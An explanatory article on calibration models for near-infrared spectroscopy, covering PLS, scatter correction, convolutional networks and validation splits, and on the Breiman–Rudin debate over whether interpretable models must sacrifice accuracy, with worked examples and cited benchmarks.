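# Interpretable models versus more accurate black boxes in scientific and industrial measurement

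## How a sensor signal becomes a measured value

Many scientific and industrial instruments do not measure the quantity their users want. A near-infrared spectrometer pointed at a mango records how much light returns at several hundred wavelengths, but the grower wants to know the sugar content. A gas sensor puts out a voltage, but its owner wants to know the concentration of carbon monoxide in parts per million. A calibration model, which is a formula or a trained model, converts the sensor's signal into the value on the display. People build it from samples they have already measured with a reference method, a trusted and usually slower measurement such as drying a sample in an oven or running it through a chromatograph.

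Some calibration models are simple enough for a chemist to follow, but neural networks with thousands of adjustable numbers often predict better, at least on the data at hand. The choice matters to a packhouse that sorts fruit by sugar content, or to a factory that releases tablets based on a spectrum. Near-infrared spectroscopy is a good first example because chemists have built calibration models for it for decades and its signal is hard to interpret without one.

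### One near-infrared reading

Near-infrared light has wavelengths of roughly 780 to 2500 nanometres (nm), just beyond visible red. Bonds between hydrogen and oxygen, carbon or nitrogen absorb it. The instrument sends light of intensity *I*₀ into a sample, measures the intensity *I* that comes out, and reports the absorbance:

*A* = −log₁₀(*I* / *I*₀)

The absorbance is 1 if a tenth of the light comes out and 2 if a hundredth does. Absorbance is logarithmic because each extra millimetre of sample removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so the intensity falls exponentially with distance. According to *Beer–Lambert law for optical tissue diagnostics*, Pierre Bouguer described this in 1729 and Johann Heinrich Lambert put it into mathematical form in 1760.

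The Beer–Lambert law relates absorbance to concentration. *Applications of NIR Spectroscopy and Chemometrics for Food Authentication and Safety* (Pellicorio, Colombo and Papetti, 2026) gives it as *A* = *ε c l*, where *A* is the absorbance, *c* is the concentration in moles per litre, *l* is the light's path length in centimetres, and *ε* is a constant for how strongly the substance absorbs at that wavelength. Doubling the concentration doubles the absorbance. If nothing else absorbed at some wavelength where the substance did, calibration would only require dividing the absorbance by *ε l*.

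Real samples rarely meet the conditions of the Beer-Lambert law. Roger, Mallet and Marini (2022) point out in *Preprocessing NIR Spectra for Aquaphotomics* that the law holds for light that passes straight through a dilute sample without scattering. In a grape or a heap of flour, cell walls and particles bend the light's path. A longer path multiplies the absorbance by some factor *k*, and light that scatters away from the detector is counted as absorbed, which adds a baseline. The measured absorbance is then *k* times the ideal one, plus a baseline that changes slowly with wavelength, plus noise. Both *k* and the baseline vary from sample to sample for reasons that may have nothing to do with concentration.

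The other difficulty is that absorption bands overlap. Near-infrared bands are weak and broad, and are overtones and combinations of molecular vibrations whose main absorptions lie further into the infrared. Passos (2026), in *Convolutional Neural Networks in Vis-NIR Chemometrics*, gives the example of sugar in fresh fruit. Water makes up 85 to 90% of many such samples and has a band near 970 nm that is 50 to 100 nm wide. The sugars absorb at about 910 to 930 nm, on the flank of that band, and typically orders of magnitude more weakly. Passos argues that an accurate sugar model therefore often does not detect the sugar's own absorption. Dissolved sugar alters the hydrogen bonds between water molecules, and the model detects the resulting slight change in the shape of the water band, which temperature also affects.

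### Two wavelengths and a negative coefficient

When several substances absorb light at once, their absorbances add. For example, an instrument might measure a mixture of an analyte (the substance of interest) and one interfering substance at two wavelengths, λ₁ and λ₂. Per unit of concentration, the analyte's absorbance is 1.0 at λ₁ and 0.4 at λ₂, and the interfering substance's is 0.5 at λ₁ and 1.0 at λ₂.

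Now suppose the mixture holds 0.2 units of analyte and 0.3 of interferent. A chemist who used λ₁ alone, where the analyte absorbs most, would get an absorbance of 0.35 and report 0.35 units, far too much, with no sign in that single number that anything was wrong. Using both wavelengths, the chemist can look for coefficients *b*₁ and *b*₂ that return exactly 1 for a unit of analyte and 0 for a unit of interferent:

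1.0 *b*₁ + 0.4 *b*₂ = 1

0.5 *b*₁ + 1.0 *b*₂ = 0

The lower equation gives *b*₁ = −2 *b*₂. Putting that into the upper one gives *b*₂ = −0.625 and *b*₁ = 1.25.

| | λ₁ | λ₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbance per unit of analyte | 1.0 | 0.4 | |
| Absorbance per unit of interferent | 0.5 | 1.0 | |
| Coefficient | 1.25 | −0.625 | |
| Absorbance of the mixture | 0.35 | 0.38 | |
| Coefficient × absorbance | 0.4375 | −0.2375 | 0.2 |

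The coefficient at λ₂ is negative although the analyte absorbs there. The signal at λ₂ mainly measures the interferent, and the negative coefficient subtracts the interferent's contribution. The model is exactly right, but anyone who read its coefficients as the analyte's spectrum would conclude that it was broken. *Uncertainty estimation and figures of merit for multivariate calibration* (Olivieri, Faber and colleagues, 2006), a technical report of the international chemistry union IUPAC, gives a similar case, with a coefficient of −0.12 at a wavelength where the analyte absorbs 2.5 per unit.

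The coefficients also depend on what else is in the sample. If the interferent instead absorbs 1.0 at λ₁ and 0.5 at λ₂, much like the analyte, the correct coefficients become 5 and −10, even though the analyte has not changed. The new model is also far more sensitive to measurement error. An error of 0.01 in the absorbance at λ₂ shifts the answer by 0.1 units, compared with about 0.006 before.

### Why ordinary regression fails on a spectrum

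That calculation needed the pure spectrum of every substance in the mixture. For orange juice or diesel fuel nobody has the full list of ingredients, let alone their spectra. So chemists go the other way round. They collect samples, record a spectrum and a reference value for each, and let a regression find the coefficients. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error:

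*b* = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ*y*

X is a table of absorbances with one row per sample and one column per wavelength, and *y* is the list of reference values.

Fitting a whole spectrum by ordinary least squares usually requires more samples than are available. Brereton (2000), in *Introduction to multivariate calibration in analytical chemistry*, uses 25 mixtures of ten hydrocarbons, measured at 131 ultraviolet wavelengths. This gives 25 equations for 131 unknown coefficients, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the 25 reference values equally well, and the matrix XᵀX has no inverse.

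More samples would not fully solve the problem, because the inputs are collinear, or strongly correlated. Absorbances at neighbouring wavelengths, for example, rise and fall together. *PLS TUTORIAL*, a set of teaching slides, shows the effect with six samples and two nearly identical inputs. Changing one input value from 0.21 to 0.23 moves the fitted coefficients from 10.3 and −6.92 to 2.96 and 0.28, while the share of variation that the model accounts for stays at 98%. The sum of the coefficients only changes from 3.38 to 3.24, so the data largely determine the sum but barely constrain how it is split between the inputs. The model can still predict well as long as the inputs keep varying together, but a chemist cannot reliably interpret either coefficient on its own.

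One solution is to use a few wavelengths. For pyrene, one of the ten hydrocarbons, Brereton uses four between 331 and 349 nm. This reduces the typical error on the calibration samples to 9.3% of the mean concentration, from 23.3% with a single wavelength. Two of the four coefficients are negative. The method discards the rest of the spectrum, though, and someone has to choose the wavelengths.

### Partial least squares

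Partial least squares (PLS) keeps every wavelength and compresses them into a few components that predict the target. Wold, Sjöström and Eriksson (2001), in *PLS-regression*, attribute its usefulness to the way it copes with many noisy, collinear variables. For a single target, the procedure that Mevik, Wehrens and Liland, in *Introduction to the pls Package*, set out comes down to this:

1. Subtract from each wavelength its average over all samples, and do the same for the reference values.
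2. Give each wavelength a weight in proportion to its covariance with the target, so that wavelengths that vary with the target count for more.
3. For each sample, multiply the absorbances by the weights and add them up. The sum is the sample's score on this component, one number in place of several hundred.
4. Regress the spectra on the scores. This gives the loadings, one per wavelength, which describe the spectral pattern that goes with the component. Regress the target on the scores as well, which gives a single number *q*, the change in the target per unit of score.
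5. Subtract everything this component accounts for from both the spectra and the target. Return to step 2 with what is left.
6. After a few components, stop, and combine the weights, loadings and *q* values into one regression coefficient per wavelength.

Like the two-wavelength example, the finished model multiplies each absorbance by its coefficient and adds the results. For one of Brereton's pyrene mixtures, multiplying the score on component one, 0.333, by its *q* of 0.0607 gives a contribution of 0.020 milligrams per litre. Component two contributes 0.127 × 0.318, or 0.040. Adding both to the average of 0.456 gives an estimate of 0.516, against a true value of 0.456. With ten components, the estimate is 0.438.

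Analysts decide how many components to keep by testing the model, usually with the root mean square error of prediction (RMSEP). This is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and reference values, calculated on samples that were not used to build the model. RMSEP has the same units as the measured quantity, and squaring the differences makes it sensitive to a few large errors.

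Mevik and colleagues demonstrate the method by predicting the octane number of 60 gasoline samples from their spectra, measured at 401 wavelengths. They build the model on 50 samples and keep the last ten for testing. They also cross-validate by predicting each of the 50 from a model built on the other 49.

| Components | Octane variation fitted in training | RMSEP, cross-validation | RMSEP, ten test samples |
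|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.545 | 1.537 |
| 1 | 29.4% | 1.357 | 1.170 |
| 2 | 96.9% | 0.297 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 97.9% | 0.252 | 0.234 |
| 6 | 99.0% | 0.232 | 0.270 |
| 10 | 99.4% | 0.267 | 0.612 |

The first component captures 78% of the variation in the spectra but only 29% of the variation in octane, so the largest differences between spectra mostly reflect something other than octane. Mevik and colleagues judge two components to be enough. With more, the fit to the training samples keeps improving slightly, but the extra components describe noise, and by ten components the test error has more than doubled. The test set has only ten samples, and a different ten would change the figures in the last column somewhat, but the pattern is typical.

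RMSEP has two limits when used to compare models. It is an average, so it describes the model and not the reliability of any one reading, as Olivieri and colleagues stress. It also includes the reference method's errors, which makes differences between models look smaller. Faber, Schreutelkamp and Vedder describe a case where the reference values have an uncertainty of 0.2%, and the estimated prediction error cannot drop below that figure however good the model is. Suppose one model's true error is 0.1 and another's is 0.05. With independent reference noise of 0.2, their apparent errors are about 0.22 and 0.21, so the model with half the true error looks only 8% better.

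### Correcting the signal first

PLS can treat an added baseline much as it treats an interferent, but its fixed coefficients cannot divide by the multiplier *k*, which differs from sample to sample. Chemists therefore correct the spectra before fitting a model.

Scatter correction has two common forms. Standard normal variate (SNV) subtracts each spectrum's own mean and divides by its own standard deviation. Multiplicative scatter correction (MSC) fits each spectrum to a reference, usually the average spectrum of the set, as *a* times the reference plus *b*, then subtracts *b* and divides by *a*. Taking the first derivative of a spectrum removes a constant baseline offset, and taking the second also removes a linear baseline. Differences between neighbouring points amplify noise, so the usual method, Savitzky–Golay, fits a low-degree polynomial within a moving window and differentiates it.

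These corrections change what the model's coefficients refer to. After a second derivative, a coefficient multiplies the curvature of the spectrum at a wavelength instead of the absorbance there. SNV can spread variation from some wavelengths to others, as Roger and colleagues show with simulated spectra. Each spectrum has four peaks, only two of which vary with the substances of interest. After SNV the other two vary about as much, because SNV corrects every wavelength using the mean and standard deviation of the whole spectrum, which include the signal the chemist wants to keep. This often does no harm to prediction, but an analyst who looks for chemistry in the corrected spectrum can find it at wavelengths where there was none. The wrong correction can also add a disturbance that was not in the original spectra. Roger and colleagues introduced baselines this way when they subtracted fitted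 baselines from spectra of 150 grapes, whose main disturbance was the multiplying effect of berry size.

### What a convolutional network does differently

A convolutional neural network (CNN) can take over part of this work. Its basic operation slides a filter, a short row of *k* weights *w*, along the spectrum *x*. At each position *i* it multiplies the weights by the absorbances beneath them and adds the products:

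*y*[*i*] = *w*[0] *x*[*i*] + *w*[1] *x*[*i*+1] + … + *w*[*k*−1] *x*[*i*+*k*−1]

With weights of −1, 0 and 1, the filter outputs the local slope, which approximates a first derivative. A CNN learns its weights during training, which starts from arbitrary values and gradually adjusts all the weights in the network to reduce the prediction error. Passos cites several studies in which filters trained on raw spectra came to resemble the derivatives and smoothing operations that chemists already used.

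A network has many filters, arranged in layers. After each layer it applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the next layer's filters slide over the results. Outputs of later layers therefore draw on more wavelengths. With filters five points wide, one output of the second layer draws on nine. The width of a filter also affects which chemical features it can respond to. At the usual spacing of 1 to 3 nm, a three-point filter covers 3 to 9 nm, over which the broad water band looks almost like a straight line. A 31-point filter covers 30 to 90 nm and can respond to the shape of the band.

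A CNN differs from PLS mainly in its nonlinear steps. Without them, its layers would collapse into a single weighted sum with one coefficient per wavelength. The nonlinear steps make the effective weight of each wavelength depend on the rest of the spectrum. A CNN can therefore approximate a correction that differs between a large berry and a small one, which PLS cannot do on raw spectra. *Artificial Intelligence as the Next Layer of Chemometrics* (2026), an article in the trade magazine *Spectroscopy*, recommends such models once linear PLS has reached its limits, for instance when the calibration errors follow a repeatable pattern. However, no list of coefficients describes the network, and it has many more parameters to fit than PLS does, often from fewer than a thousand samples.

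### Random and blocked tests

An RMSEP depends on which samples the tester holds back. Testers commonly split the samples at random, training on most of them and testing on the rest. A blocked test instead holds back whole seasons, batches, instruments or sites.

Suppose someone scans 100 fruit from an orchard on each of ten days, and the spectrometer's baseline is slightly different every day. The fruit is ripening, so its sugar content also differs between days. If a random fifth of the fruit is held back for testing, about 80 fruit from every day remain in the training set. A flexible model can then use the baseline to identify the day and predict that day's average sugar content. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the target in the collected data without being caused by it. It lowers the error on the random test set but fails on fruit scanned on an eleventh day, and holding back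 entire days for testing would reveal this failure.

Passos treats the way data are split into training and test sets as a hidden setting that can change which model performs best. Random splits may favour networks that exploit features shared by samples from the same batch or instrument, and simpler models sometimes do better under blocked tests. Published studies that test CNNs against PLS are therefore hard to compare when their splits differ, and a claim that a network is more accurate means little unless the reader knows which data were held out for testing.

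The test should reproduce the changes that the instrument will encounter in use, so blocking is not always fairer than a random split. Brereton imagines a model that reliably measures vitamin C in orange juice from one region of Spain and is then used on juice from Brazil. Testing it on more Spanish juice would not show whether it works on Brazilian juice. For a factory with one steady supplier, a random split may provide most of the information needed.

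### What a person can understand about a model

People who call a calibration model interpretable may mean that they can follow its arithmetic, relate it to known chemistry, or explain a particular prediction. They can sometimes follow the arithmetic without being able to do either of the others.

The arithmetic of a PLS model fits in a spreadsheet, so anyone with the coefficients can repeat a prediction and see how it would change if one absorbance changed. Kalivas and Spiers, in *Perspective on Chemometric Data Analysis Processes*, call this interpretation, which covers how a model makes a prediction. They reserve the word explanation for why the coefficients have the values they have, and they think this is out of reach for chemical data. Everything around the analyte in a sample alters its signal, in ways that nobody can fully separate. Many different sets of coefficients also predict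 equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Kalivas and Spiers drew 10,000 random selections of near-infrared wavelengths for each of three subset sizes and found many models that predicted well from different wavelengths.

Their conclusion that even linear models are not fundamentally explainable seems too strong as a general rule. In the two-wavelength example, the value −0.625 can be fully explained because both pure spectra are available. Flour and fruit have no such spectra available, so the objection is hard to answer for them. A chemist who explains each bump in a PLS coefficient plot is probably giving one of many possible explanations.

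A chemist can still test the link to chemistry, as Passos proposes for CNNs applied to fruit. If sugar acts by deforming the water band, the information should lie more on the band's shoulders, where a small shift changes the absorbance most, than at its peak. The analyst therefore records the shoulder regions and the expected loss of accuracy before training, then removes those regions and checks the error. The same procedure would suit PLS. It is better at refuting an explanation than confirming one, because a change in temperature also shifts the water band and would affect the same shoulders.

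In a linear model, the contributions to a single prediction add up exactly. The prediction for the mixture above was 0.2 because λ₁ contributed 0.4375 and λ₂ subtracted 0.2375. These contributions fully account for the sum, but a grower cannot use them to determine whether a fruit failed its grade because it was low in sugar or only because it was cold.

A model is inherently interpretable if a person with domain knowledge can follow from its form how it reaches a result. The two-wavelength model clearly qualifies. PLS qualifies for its arithmetic, but its chemistry is harder to follow once it has 401 coefficients that act on second derivatives. A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces after training. It may cover the whole model, by ranking the spectral regions that matter overall, or one sample, as when SHAP divides a prediction among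 the inputs. Such an explanation can misdescribe a model even when the model's predictions are right, which is one reason the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for inherently interpretable models in high-stakes decisions.

A model may be called a black box because it is too complicated for a person to follow or because its owner keeps its workings secret, and these problems have different remedies. A CNN with published weights has the first problem, since anyone can inspect the weights without understanding how the model works. A handheld meter has the second if it runs a PLS model whose few hundred coefficients the manufacturer does not disclose. Publishing the coefficients would make the meter's model open to inspection, but users of the CNN must choose a simpler model or rely on post hoc explanation. None of these remedies provides traceability, the documented chain of comparisons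 that ties a reading to a recognised standard.

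## The debate over whether interpretability costs accuracy

Many people who build predictive models assume that a model simple enough to follow must predict less well than one that is not. If they are right, a laboratory that insists on following its calibration model pays for this in measurement error. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued about the assumption for 25 years, mostly with medical, financial and legal data. The case for accepting an opaque model has four premises:

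1. The relationship between the inputs and the target is too complicated for a simple formula.
2. A more flexible model therefore predicts better.
3. Its accuracy on test data will carry over to the conditions of use.
4. Users gain more from the extra accuracy than they would from being able to follow the model.

Each premise can be false independently. A network may beat PLS on randomly held-out fruit but lose to it on next year's crop. Or its advantage may be real but too small to change any fruit's grade.

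### Breiman's defence of black boxes

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) is the best-known defence of opaque models. Breiman, a statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, divided his profession into two cultures. In the data-modelling culture, analysts assume a formula for how nature produced the data, fit its coefficients and draw conclusions from them. In the algorithmic culture, they treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts new cases well. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data-modelling culture and thought they often reached questionable conclusions because they seldom checked how accurately their formulas predicted.

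Much of Breiman's evidence compared single decision trees with random forests. A decision tree asks a series of yes–no questions about the inputs, and a person can read it from top to bottom. A forest consists of many trees, say 50 or 100, each grown with some randomness, and its prediction is their majority vote. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

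| Data set | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass types | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |

Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He advised analysts to go for accuracy first and then try to understand the result.

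Breiman also denied that people learn more from a model they can read, writing that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." One of his examples used data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each. Predicting survival for everyone is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a random forest 12.3%. The regression's coefficients pointed to variables 7 and 11, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, more often than predicting survival for everyone. To find out which variables the forest relied on, Breiman scrambled one at a time and recorded how much the error rose. This singled out variables 12 and 17, which are so strongly correlated that either can replace the other.

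The same example also contains some evidence for the other side. A logistic regression on variable 12 alone was wrong 15.7% of the time, which was better than the regression on all 19 variables and closed more than half the gap between guessing and the forest. Breiman chose the variable using the same patients, which makes the error rate look better than it should. Still, once the forest had helped him find the variable, he could make predictions without it.

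### The claim that the trade-off is a myth

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A few cases in which an opaque model is more accurate do not refute this, because Rudin denies only that the trade-off is necessary. Rudin also criticises a chart of the supposed trade-off in a programme announcement from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The chart has no units on its axes and is not based on data. Rudin asks which algorithms a chart based on real data would include, and whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 deep network.

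Breiman helped to develop that 1984 method, CART, and used it for his single trees. CART picks its questions by rules of thumb and does not search for the best tree overall. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, a direct reply to Breiman, Rudin (2025) points out that computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. The table above therefore compares forests with the trees that CART found, which may not be the best of their size.

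Rudin thinks that Breiman's other simple model, linear regression, was too simple. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each input a curve in place of a single coefficient:

prediction = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

In an additive model, a person can plot the curve for each input and read off what that input contributes. The curves can also take shapes that a linear model cannot reproduce, such as a predicted risk that falls with age and then levels off. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, replied to Breiman at the time that an additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman answered that the case was an exception.

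Rudin's other reason is that people can use an interpretable first model to find errors and build a better one. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, including manhole fires and explosions, from free-text trouble tickets and cable records that went back to the 19th century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been produced. Correcting these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did. The project is good evidence that reading a model helps, but weaker evidence that an interpretable model was necessary, since a team could also have looked for errors by studying an opaque model's worst predictions.

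### Whether a spectrum has meaningful features

Rudin says her claim applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, after some preprocessing. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) define this limit more precisely by distinguishing tabular data, where each column (such as a patient's age or number of past strokes) is a useful predictor on its own, from raw data such as images or sound, where a single pixel or bit is of little use alone. They accept that neural networks currently have an advantage on raw data.

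A spectrum falls between raw and tabular data. Unlike a pixel, a wavelength has a fixed physical meaning. For example, 970 nm lies in the water band for every fruit. But the absorbance at one wavelength is hard to use alone because of the overlapping bands and light scattering described earlier, so an uncorrected near-infrared spectrum is closer to raw data. Preprocessing and PLS turn it into a small table with a few scores per sample, although a score that combines several hundred wavelengths is harder to interpret than a patient's age.

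People can also build the features by hand, as Breiman did in a consulting project of the 1970s. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to use a compound's mass spectrum to tell whether it contained chlorine. The spectrum records how often fragments of each molecular weight appear when the molecule breaks up. Standard statistical methods were hard to apply because the spectra differed in length. Breiman researched the marks that chlorine leaves and wrote 1,500 yes–no questions that a decision tree could apply to any spectrum, so the meaningful features came from chemical knowledge rather than from the instrument. After training on 25,000 compounds, the tree was 95% accurate on a random test set of 5,000, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. Breiman gives no opaque model for comparison, so it is unknown whether one would have been more accurate.

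Temperatures, pressures and flow rates from a chemical plant are closer to tabular data than raw spectra are, because each variable already means something to the plant's operators. If Rudin is right, any loss of accuracy from using a simple model should be smallest on data like these and larger on raw spectra.

Part of the dispute is about the word "interpretable". Rudin and colleagues concede that making a model very small almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat. They deny a general trade-off because they define interpretability more broadly, as any set of constraints that helps people in a particular field understand the model, its predictions or the data. For images, this includes neural networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with earlier examples. This definition makes their claim easier to defend but less useful to a chemist who wants to follow the whole calculation.

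### Why noisy data favour simple models

There is also a mathematical argument for expecting simple models to do well. It starts from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a linear regression, and usually many of the resulting models come within 1% of the best but differ in which variables they make look important.

The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is within ε of the best:

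*R*(ε) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε }

*F* is the class of models being considered, *L*(*f*) is the loss, or average error, of model *f* on the data, and *f*\* is the model in *F* with the smallest loss. Among the gasoline models described earlier, with cross-validated error as the loss, the best one listed had six components and an error of 0.232. If ε is 0.04, the set also includes the models with three components (0.252) and ten components (0.267), but not the one with two (0.297). The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of all models in *F* that belong to the set.

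Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) that a large Rashomon set is a sign that a simple, accurate model exists, even if nobody has found it yet. Models are close together if they make similar predictions. Suppose the set is large enough to contain some complex model *g* and every model within a distance δ of it. If every complex model has a simple one within δ, then *g* does too, and that simple model is in the set.

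The conclusion depends on both assumptions. A curve with two bends may closely approximate one with five, but no linear formula can closely approximate division by a scatter multiplier that varies widely from berry to berry. PLS models may therefore be unable to approximate the best network closely on raw spectra, but scatter correction may make this possible.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why noise should make it more likely that some simple model is close to the best. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of cases, and clerical errors then flip a random 20% of the labels. Its apparent error becomes 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 23%. The variance of its loss, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for an error rate *p*, rises from 0.048 to 0.177. Semenova and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a near-best model can do on new data than in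 training. One term of that limit grows with the square root of this variance, so it almost doubles here, other things being equal. An analyst who sees the gap between training and new data in cross-validation will switch to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees, in which a larger fraction of the models is close to the best.

Semenova and colleagues checked parts of this chain on real data. On four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees as they added label noise, and on 19 datasets the simpler model classes had larger Rashomon ratios. They also proved a version for noisy inputs, which is closer to what happens in a spectrometer, using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Random noise in the inputs acts like a stronger penalty, and the Rashomon ratio grows. Their proofs cover convenient special cases, which they present as illustrations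 that each step is reasonable.

Breiman's table fits the theory fairly well. On the diabetes data, the forest barely improved on the tree and still misclassified about a quarter of the patients. On letters and handwritten digits, which people can nearly always read, it cut the tree's error by more than 60%. Rudin makes a similar distinction. Huge networks dominate problems where the right answer is certain, such as whether a picture contains a chair, but Rudin argues that they have no such advantage on noisy problems.

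With noisy reference values, however, a tie between a simple model and a network is weaker evidence for the simple model. When a bank predicts loan defaults, the randomness is in the outcome it cares about. In calibration, the user wants the true concentration, but much of the noise can come from the reference method. Because that noise hides differences between models, two of them might fall in the same Rashomon set even though one is twice as accurate at predicting the true concentration. Averaging repeated reference measurements would help to separate the models.

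The Rashomon effect also limits what people can learn from the simple model, for example from the bumps in a PLS coefficient plot. Breiman introduced the effect to make this point. Rudin accepts it and recommends other methods for finding causes, such as measuring a variable's importance across many good models. On this view, a readable calibration model is useful mainly for finding mistakes and deciding when to trust a reading.

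### Benchmarks on tabular data

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) tested the supposed trade-off by comparing seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 model runs. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) call the result strong evidence against the trade-off, but note that the study covers few datasets and leaves out other kinds of interpretable model.

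Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real-world datasets. They used nine methods on 137 regression problems, where the target is a number, and seven on 79 classification problems with two classes. They compared these methods only with one another, not with black boxes such as random forests or deep networks, so their study cannot show how much interpretability reduces accuracy.

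It does show that the choice of interpretable model matters a great deal in regression, which includes most calibration problems. The explainable boosting machine, a GAM that builds its curves from many small trees, ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, came close behind, and plain linear regression was near the bottom. An analyst who used linear regression to represent all interpretable models would therefore overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. In classification, the performance of most methods was hard to distinguish.

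Two of their findings are especially relevant to spectra. Boosting machines lost accuracy when there were many inputs relative to the number of samples, while linear models and symbolic regression held up better. A calibration set with 401 wavelengths and 60 samples is an extreme case, and a GAM with 401 curves would be hard to follow. The study did not test PLS. Billa and colleagues also tested the models on a quarter of the range of target values that they had left out of training, much like testing a sugar model on fruit sweeter than any it was built on. The boosting machine, symbolic regression and a neural form of GAM still ranked highest, but decision trees and polynomial regression ranked lower than before.

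Interpretable models can take more work to build. In the study by Billa and colleagues, an algorithm that searches for the best small tree took roughly a hundred times as long as an ordinary tree algorithm. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can require more computing and expert time, but considers the effort worthwhile when a wrong prediction has serious consequences.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity. It cites Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the use. Rudin has similarly proposed that anyone who introduces a black box for a high-stakes decision should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on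 the same task. This would take little effort in spectroscopy, where software can fit a PLS model to a typical calibration set in seconds. A stricter proposal would forbid the black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well.

### Whether testing can replace understanding

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors can be justified in using a more accurate opaque model without understanding it, provided that careful tests have established its accuracy. Doctors already use some treatments on this basis. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, because they had good evidence that it did. Theories of how a treatment works have also often turned out to be wrong, so a plausible explanation can make doctors too confident in a treatment.

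Philosophers call this kind of position reliabilism, and it suits measuring instruments well. Few people who use a blood glucose meter could describe its calibration model. A packhouse that checks some fruit against the reference method every week may know more about its network's errors than a competitor that understands its PLS model but never checks it.

Grote (2023), in *Philosophy of Medicine*, objects that performance results for machine-learning models do not transfer to new settings the way results of randomised drug trials do. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that was using the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine rather than the condition of the patient's lungs. Its accuracy could drop in a hospital with different equipment. Calibration models can also lose accuracy when a lamp ages or a supplier changes.

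Blocked tests and continued checks after installation can answer much of this objection to London's position. But tests cover only the conditions someone thought to include. A chemist who knows that a sugar model depends on the shape of the water band can expect errors with cold fruit before anyone has scanned any. Rudin and colleagues say that interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions and where people can verify the output afterwards. The two sides disagree most when errors are serious and reference measurements are too slow or too rare to catch them.

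### Problems that may have no simple solution

Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Sargsyan and Hsu (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that in quantum chemistry the most accurate models may have to be opaque. Quantum chemists calculate a molecule's energy and other properties from the Schrödinger equation. The computation needed to solve it exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons, and even quantum computers probably cannot solve the general problem efficiently.

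Chemists therefore use approximations. The most common approach needs a formula, called a functional, that relates the energy to the electron density. Nobody knows the exact functional, and researchers have proposed more than 400 approximate ones. Sargsyan and Hsu cite a study of 128 of them in which the energies kept getting more accurate over the decades, while the electron densities became less accurate after about 2000. They think this suggests that people had fitted formulas to energy benchmarks without getting closer to the true functional. They also think a simple, accurate formula may not exist, and that networks with millions of parameters are more promising.

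They also question how transparent the traditional methods are. The popular functional B3LYP has three mixing parameters fitted to 116 data points. A chemist can say what each term represents, but B3LYP's accuracy depends partly on errors that happen to cancel.

Quantum chemistry is a harder case for Rudin than most of Breiman's examples because the argument from noise does not apply. The training data come from calculations, and repeating a calculation on the same arrangement of atoms gives the same energy. But the mathematical result about difficulty concerns the worst case, and the molecules that chemists care about may be easier. Sargsyan and Hsu grant that whether they are easier is an open question, and defend machine learning as the option that does well either way.

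A problem can be hard to compute and still have a solution method that people can follow. For many molecules, chemists have CCSD(T), which is accurate enough to be called the "gold standard". It is slow, and it fails for many metals and for breaking bonds. Learned models of the forces between atoms match a traditional method that is less accurate than CCSD(T), using a ten-thousandth to a millionth of the computation. In much of quantum chemistry, then, users who accept an opaque model gain speed more than accuracy.

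The best of these networks are also only partly opaque, because their designers build in physical rules, such as that rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged or that an atom responds only to neighbours within 5 or 6 ångströms. When a network with that distance limit fails on ionic materials, chemists learn that longer-range forces matter there. Under Rudin's definition, such constraints are a limited form of interpretability.

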